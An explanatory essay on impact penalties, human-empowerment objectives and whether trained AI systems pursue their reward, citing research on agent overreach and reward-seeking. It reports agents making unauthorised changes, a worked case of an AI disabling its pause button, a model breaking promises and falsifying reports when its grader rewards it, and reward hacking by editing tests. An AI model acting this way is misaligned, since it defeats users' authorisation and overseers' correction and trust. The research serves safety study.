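A general penalty for change would handle this badly. Each file is either there or gone, which gives 32 possible states. If the agent can't recreate a file, deleting the first piece of rubbish makes half the states unreachable, for a relative reachability penalty of 0.5. Deleting the second adds 0.25, and then deleting the passwords adds only 0.125. The measure counts lost options without weighting them by importance. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps learned from human feedback,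 but then somebody has to supply the values that the general penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

Researchers therefore now tend to judge each action by whether the user authorised it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "the" email from Alice when she had sent two with the same subject. The paper reports unauthorised changes in 12.8% of successful runs, but automatically counts the ambiguous tasks as successes. Among successful runs with clear requests, the figure is 4.1%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

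Vague instructions cause more trouble when the agent controls important systems. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents maintenance jobs with varying amounts of detail missing. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or changed too much. The agents were hardly less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared live system. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, describes agents that treated a request for an explanation as permission to change the code.

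Coding agents overstep much less when their permissions are clear and they ask before continuing. When Qu and colleagues removed the statement of what the user had authorised, Claude Code's rate of overstepping rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in a program that asks before continuing, and in up to 27.7% in more permissive programs.

Developers also train models against particular side effects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not undoing them. This training addresses the same fault as the sushi test, in which an agent stops someone else from changing things, but targets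 that behaviour directly.

Recent models have improved. In a test with difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also found the newer model significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in simulated browsing and office work. OpenAI was testing its own models, however, and a rate of zero on one test does not rule out side effects elsewhere.

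Researchers still develop general penalties. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and automatically adjust the penalty's weight to meet a target rate of violations.

### Rewarding human power

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure what the agent can still do, but people's options can shrink while the agent's own options stay the same. If a robot locks people in a room and keeps the key, it can still reach every state, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of zero.

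Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose measuring people's options directly and rewarding the AI for increasing them. The AI doesn't try to guess what anyone actually wants. For each person, it considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates the probability V that the person could achieve each one, allowing for their mistakes, their limited knowledge and other people's behaviour. With the settings used in the paper's experiment, it then calculates:

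X = sum of V² over all of a person's possible goals

score for the moment = −(sum of 1/X over all people)^1.1

If someone can choose freely among four goals and be certain of achieving the chosen one, X is 4. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability, so four goals that each have a 50% chance give an X of only 1. The AI tries to raise the total of these scores over time, with later moments counting slightly less.

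Dividing 1 by X protects people who have few options. Leaving out the exponent of 1.1, which doesn't affect the order here:

| Ana's X | Ben's X | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | −1.000001 |

Taking away Ana's last choice lowers the score, even if Ben gains a million options. Locking them both in a room would also lower it.

Because people make mistakes, the objective favours longer menus only up to a point. Suppose someone is nine times as likely to pick the option they want as any other given option. With two options, they pick the right one 90% of the time and X is 1.62. X peaks at 2.53 with eight options and falls to 1.2 with 50, so the AI would offer eight.

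Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a gridworld where a locked door separates a person from the square they want to reach. The robot did not know which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without a specified task, but the test involved only one person in a very small world.

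Mistakes could do more damage under this objective than under an impact penalty, because it gives the AI a reason to change the world rather than leave things alone. Heitzig and Potham themselves point out several risks. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. It might make discoveries that only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was helping. If its model of the world was faulty, it might believe it was empowering people when it wasn't.

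The AI might even disable its own pause button. Suppose its help gives someone eight options instead of two, and a working pause button adds a ninth. Again leaving out the exponent, the AI scores −1/9 while running with the button working, −1/2 while paused and −1/8 if it disables the button. Disabling the button scores higher if the AI expects to spend more than about 3.6% of its time paused. An impact penalty that counts gains in the AI's own abilities would discourage this.

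Power is also a proxy for what people want, since someone in constant pain can have as many options as someone in good health. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a strong optimiser could sacrifice whatever their measure leaves out, so they have the AI favour higher-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one. This reduces the optimisation pressure, but the measure still leaves out the same things.

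Each person also adds a negative term to the formula. As long as the list of people is fixed, killing someone lowers the score, because they stay in the sum with no choices left. But if newborns join the list, each one lowers the score by 1/X, or 0.25 for someone with four options. An AI could then get a higher score by preventing births, even though its designers wanted to empower people. Heitzig and Potham mention population ethics among the problems that might arise, and call for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

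## Whether trained systems pursue the costs they were trained on

Weights, limits and impact penalties all change the objective, so they protect people only if the objective determines what the system does. It does for a planner such as the delivery robot, which scores every speed before choosing one and can slow down as soon as its designers raise the weight on injuries. A trained network usually doesn't calculate a score when it acts, so it would behave the same if someone deleted the reward function after training.

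### How a penalty changes a network

In the standard way of training language models, which Han adapted, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, divided by the spread of those rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the effect of each batch of answers on a behaviour:

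push towards the behaviour = learning constant × share of answers that show it × their average advantage

If half of all answers show a behaviour and their average advantage is 0.1, the push is 0.05 times the constant. If one answer in 1,000 shows it, the push is only 0.003 times the constant, even with an average advantage of 3.

The weight on a cost term affects this push only through the advantage, and it often cancels out, as Han's multiplier did. Suppose 16 answers are equally good, except that one is harmful and loses w points. The group's average is −w/16 and its spread is about 0.24w, so the harmful answer has an advantage of −3.9 whether w is 10 or 10 million. If that answer also earns 5 extra points for being helpful, the weight changes the direction of the push but not its size, since a penalty of 4 gives the answer an advantage of +3.9 and a penalty of 6 gives it −3.9.

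Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that a model's behaviour after this stage helped to predict its behaviour after reinforcement learning, though some behaviours became much more or less common. Combining a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage improved the predictions.

### Harms too rare for training to meet

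Suppose the delivery robot causes a certain kind of fatal accident once in 100,000 trips, and its designers train it on 10,000 simulated trips. The chance that the accident never happens in training is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%. In such a run the penalty for the accident never changes a reward, so a weight of a billion produces the same network as a weight of zero. A fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day would have the accident about once a day.

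| Simulated trips | Average number of accidents | Chance of no accident |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

A planner with an accurate model of the risk can take the accident into account without having had one. If the accident has a weight of a billion, the risk lowers the expected score of every trip by 10,000 points, so a robot that earns one point per delivery stays parked.

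Longer training helps, but it is hard to tell from a single accident which of the robot's many movements caused it. Any cap on rewards would also shrink the billion-point penalty to the size of the cap.

Designers can instead stage dangerous situations in a simulator. If these occur 1,000 times as often as on the street, about 100 accidents happen in 10,000 trips. Dividing the weight by 1,000 then keeps the average penalty per trip unchanged. But designers can stage only the dangers they have thought of. For the rest, they have to hope the network will treat a new danger like one it was trained on, such as a near-collision.

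### Three ways training falls short

The rare accident is an example of a wider problem. *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses the name Objective Satisfaction Assumption for the common belief that a trained model does whatever best satisfies its objective. It argues that the assumption almost never holds exactly, because of three kinds of error:

- Approximation error arises because a network of limited size may be unable to represent the best policy.
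- Estimation error arises because training uses a finite set of examples or a simulator, which differs from the world.
- Optimisation error arises because the training procedure stops before it finds the network that does best on the training data.

All three can affect the delivery robot, whose best speed is 20 km/h when injuries have a weight of 25. Its controller might allow only multiples of 6 km/h, and its simulator might undercount injuries by a fifth. Training might also start from a standstill, raise the speed one setting at a time and stop too soon.

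| Speed | How it arises | Score in the real world | Loss from this error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | Best possible | 100 | – |
| 18 km/h | Best available setting | 99 | 1 (approximation) |
| 24 km/h | Best setting in the simulator | 96 | 3 (estimation) |
| 12 km/h | Where training stopped | 84 | 12 (optimisation) |

Estimation error is the smaller of the last two here, but more computing power would not remove it, because longer training would bring the robot to 24 km/h, the best setting only in the faulty simulator.

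(*Take Goodhart Seriously* treats all three losses as zero or more, but the optimisation loss can be negative. If training had stopped at 18 km/h, the robot would have scored 99, which is 3 points better than at 24.)

These errors show that trained systems rarely maximise their objectives exactly, but not how far they fall short. A robot that scores 99 out of a possible 100 also violates the assumption. The paper goes much further and concludes that continued optimisation of general-purpose AI could plausibly lead to a loss of human control, so developers need a firm limit on it. As the paper acknowledges, this conclusion depends on how often very large errors occur, which nobody can measure without a formal statement of what people want. Not knowing how large the errors are is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that they are large.

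If the objective is bad, falling short of it can also make a system safer. One of the paper's suggestions is to stop training early, which deliberately leaves an optimisation error.

### Goals that fit the training equally well

A network can earn almost full reward in training and still have learned something other than the objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions two well-known cases. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, and a program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both looked correct on the training examples.

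A 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues distinguished between the objective that training uses to select a network and any goal that the network itself pursues. A mismatch between the two is called inner misalignment. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, it can arise even if the designers specify the objective perfectly.

Suppose every pedestrian in the delivery robot's simulator is standing or walking. A robot that avoids injuring people and a robot that avoids upright shapes then earn the same reward on every simulated trip. They behave differently only when someone is sitting on the kerb. Raising the injury weight from 25 to 25,000 still rewards both robots equally, but adding seated people to the simulator favours the one that avoids injuring people.

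### Reward as a builder of habits

A network may also have no overall goal, only a collection of habits. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* discusses a 2022 essay in which the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that trained agents pursue reward. On this view, reward strengthens whatever the network was doing before the reward arrived. If the delivery robot earns a point after steering round a crowd and stopping at a door, training strengthens the steering and the stopping. It strengthens a general tendency to seek points only if that tendency was already guiding the robot.

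Training that selects for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward during training, such as arriving at the right door.

The forum post also includes an objection from the writer gwern, who argues that reward is the target for many kinds of learning algorithms. For example, some programs predict the future reward of each available action and take the action with the highest prediction. These programs come much closer to pursuing reward than a network in which training has only strengthened certain behaviours.

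Language models raise another difficulty for Turner's view. Before reinforcement learning begins, they have already learned from a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders, so they may already reason about what a grader will reward. Training can strengthen that reasoning if it leads to higher scores. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens.

### Testing whether models side with their grader

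Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, built such an experiment. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, and they call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developer's wishes. The researchers therefore set the two against each other:

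1. They made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one programming style and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences.
2. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, without restating the preferences.
3. They measured how much more often a style appeared when the grader was the one that preferred it.

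The style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, had no right answer. The conflict between the grader's and users' preferences mattered because a model told only what the grader preferred might adopt that style, assuming users liked it too.

The researchers first tried the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had learned to please, but the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of the four sets of tasks.

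They then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on, whether that meant going against the preferences of users, those of OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and smaller and less certain on the other two. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little.

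In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The invented documents described either a grader that rewarded completing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task completed.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise if grader rewards completion | Broke promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
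|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given any documents, so the documents made a large difference mainly when they described a grader that rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern. For this model, a penalty for dishonesty might work well where the model expects the grader to apply it and poorly elsewhere.

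The results come from one training run of a model OpenAI has since replaced several times, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents could also have changed the model in ways the researchers did not intend, though they found no other explanation that fitted the trend.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a first attempt to repeat the experiment on another model, Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, and they warn that a failure could mean either that a model does not seek reward or that the method was poorly tuned. The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but not that it always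 does.

Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's tests of the internals of newer models. Researchers found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, they found an internal representation of the grader. When they pushed the model's activity away from it, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so at least some of its success in training depended on representing the grader.

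### What models learn from reward hacking

Reward hacking seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their work. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on a choice between two ways of writing a list. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the first model in particular appears to have learned something broader than editing tests.

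The harm can extend beyond coding style. A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its own models. According to Højmark and colleagues, the study found that training on overt reward hacking led to more misbehaviour on prompts unlike the training prompts. Their explanation is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task properly. The nine-proxy experiments could not have shown this, because they tested each agent only in the setting where it had learned.

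A loophole in one objective can therefore do harm outside what that objective covers. A model that learns to cheat on a coding test may become less honest with users, even though the test has no term for honesty towards them. So designers cannot judge a faulty proxy only by the damage it does to its own task.

Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. Developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable there, so the model can get its reward without going against its instructions. Later work found that models trained this way can still generalise badly. Penalising visible signs of misconduct is also unreliable, because it can teach a model to hide the misconduct.

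### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests one reason reward-seeking could spread. If a system trains on a single kind of task, a habit that suits the task and a strategy of working out what the grader wants can both earn reward in every episode. With 1,000 equally common kinds of task, the general strategy can still earn reward in every episode, but each task-specific habit can earn it in only one episode in a thousand.

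Reward-seeking can therefore win in the toy model even if it starts very rare, as long as training is varied enough. Multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold drop in reward-seeking's starting probability.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines more broadly why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind these changes. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups.

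If the toy model is right about varied training, developers face an awkward choice, because varied training is also the usual remedy for goals that merely happen to fit the training data. Adding seated pedestrians to the simulator lowers the reward of a robot that avoids only upright shapes, but it doesn't affect a system that correctly predicts what the grader will reward, since that system earns full reward in every situation the designers add.

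### Which results about ideal optimisers carry over

Results that depend only on differences in reward carry over best to trained systems. A penalty that is the same for every option changes nothing in training either, because subtracting the group's average reward removes it. Training does not discourage a harm that never affects the reward, and it can strengthen behaviour that exploits a faulty measure.

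The theorem about incomplete objectives applies less well to trained systems. It predicts that whatever the proxy omits will fall to its minimum, but it assumes that the system maximises the proxy. A language model that learned from human text may keep habits that protect people even if its later training never rewards those habits. It is more likely to lose them if breaking them earns extra reward.

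A penalty weight determines the exact trade-off a planner makes, but not the one a trained network makes. A planner that gains 1 point per delivery and loses 25 per injury accepts one more injury for 26 more deliveries. A network trained with the same weight could accept an injury for a single delivery on an unfamiliar street, and drive very slowly on a street where it had many accidents in training. So an indifference point shows how much risk the objective tolerates, but not how much the network will take. The indifference point is still worth calculating, because an objective that ranks a crash above parking can train a car to drive badly.

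Limits on harm also become less reliable after training. Multiplier training can bring average harm below a limit in the situations it samples, but the finished network may not have learned the limit as a rule to follow. If the streets change, harm can rise above the limit without the network responding.

Predictions of elaborate strategies, such as a drone cutting off its operator, depend most on what the system has learned. A trained network will do such a thing only if training strengthened similar actions, or if the network has learned a goal and can plan towards it. Language-model agents can already plan, but their plans would serve the goal they learned, which may differ from the objective their developers wrote.

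If that goal is the grader's approval, the reasoning about ideal optimisers applies again, with the grader's judgement as the objective. Such a system would avoid harming people when it expected the grader to penalise the harm. The penalty would give it no reason to avoid harm if it expected no grader, or one it could fool.
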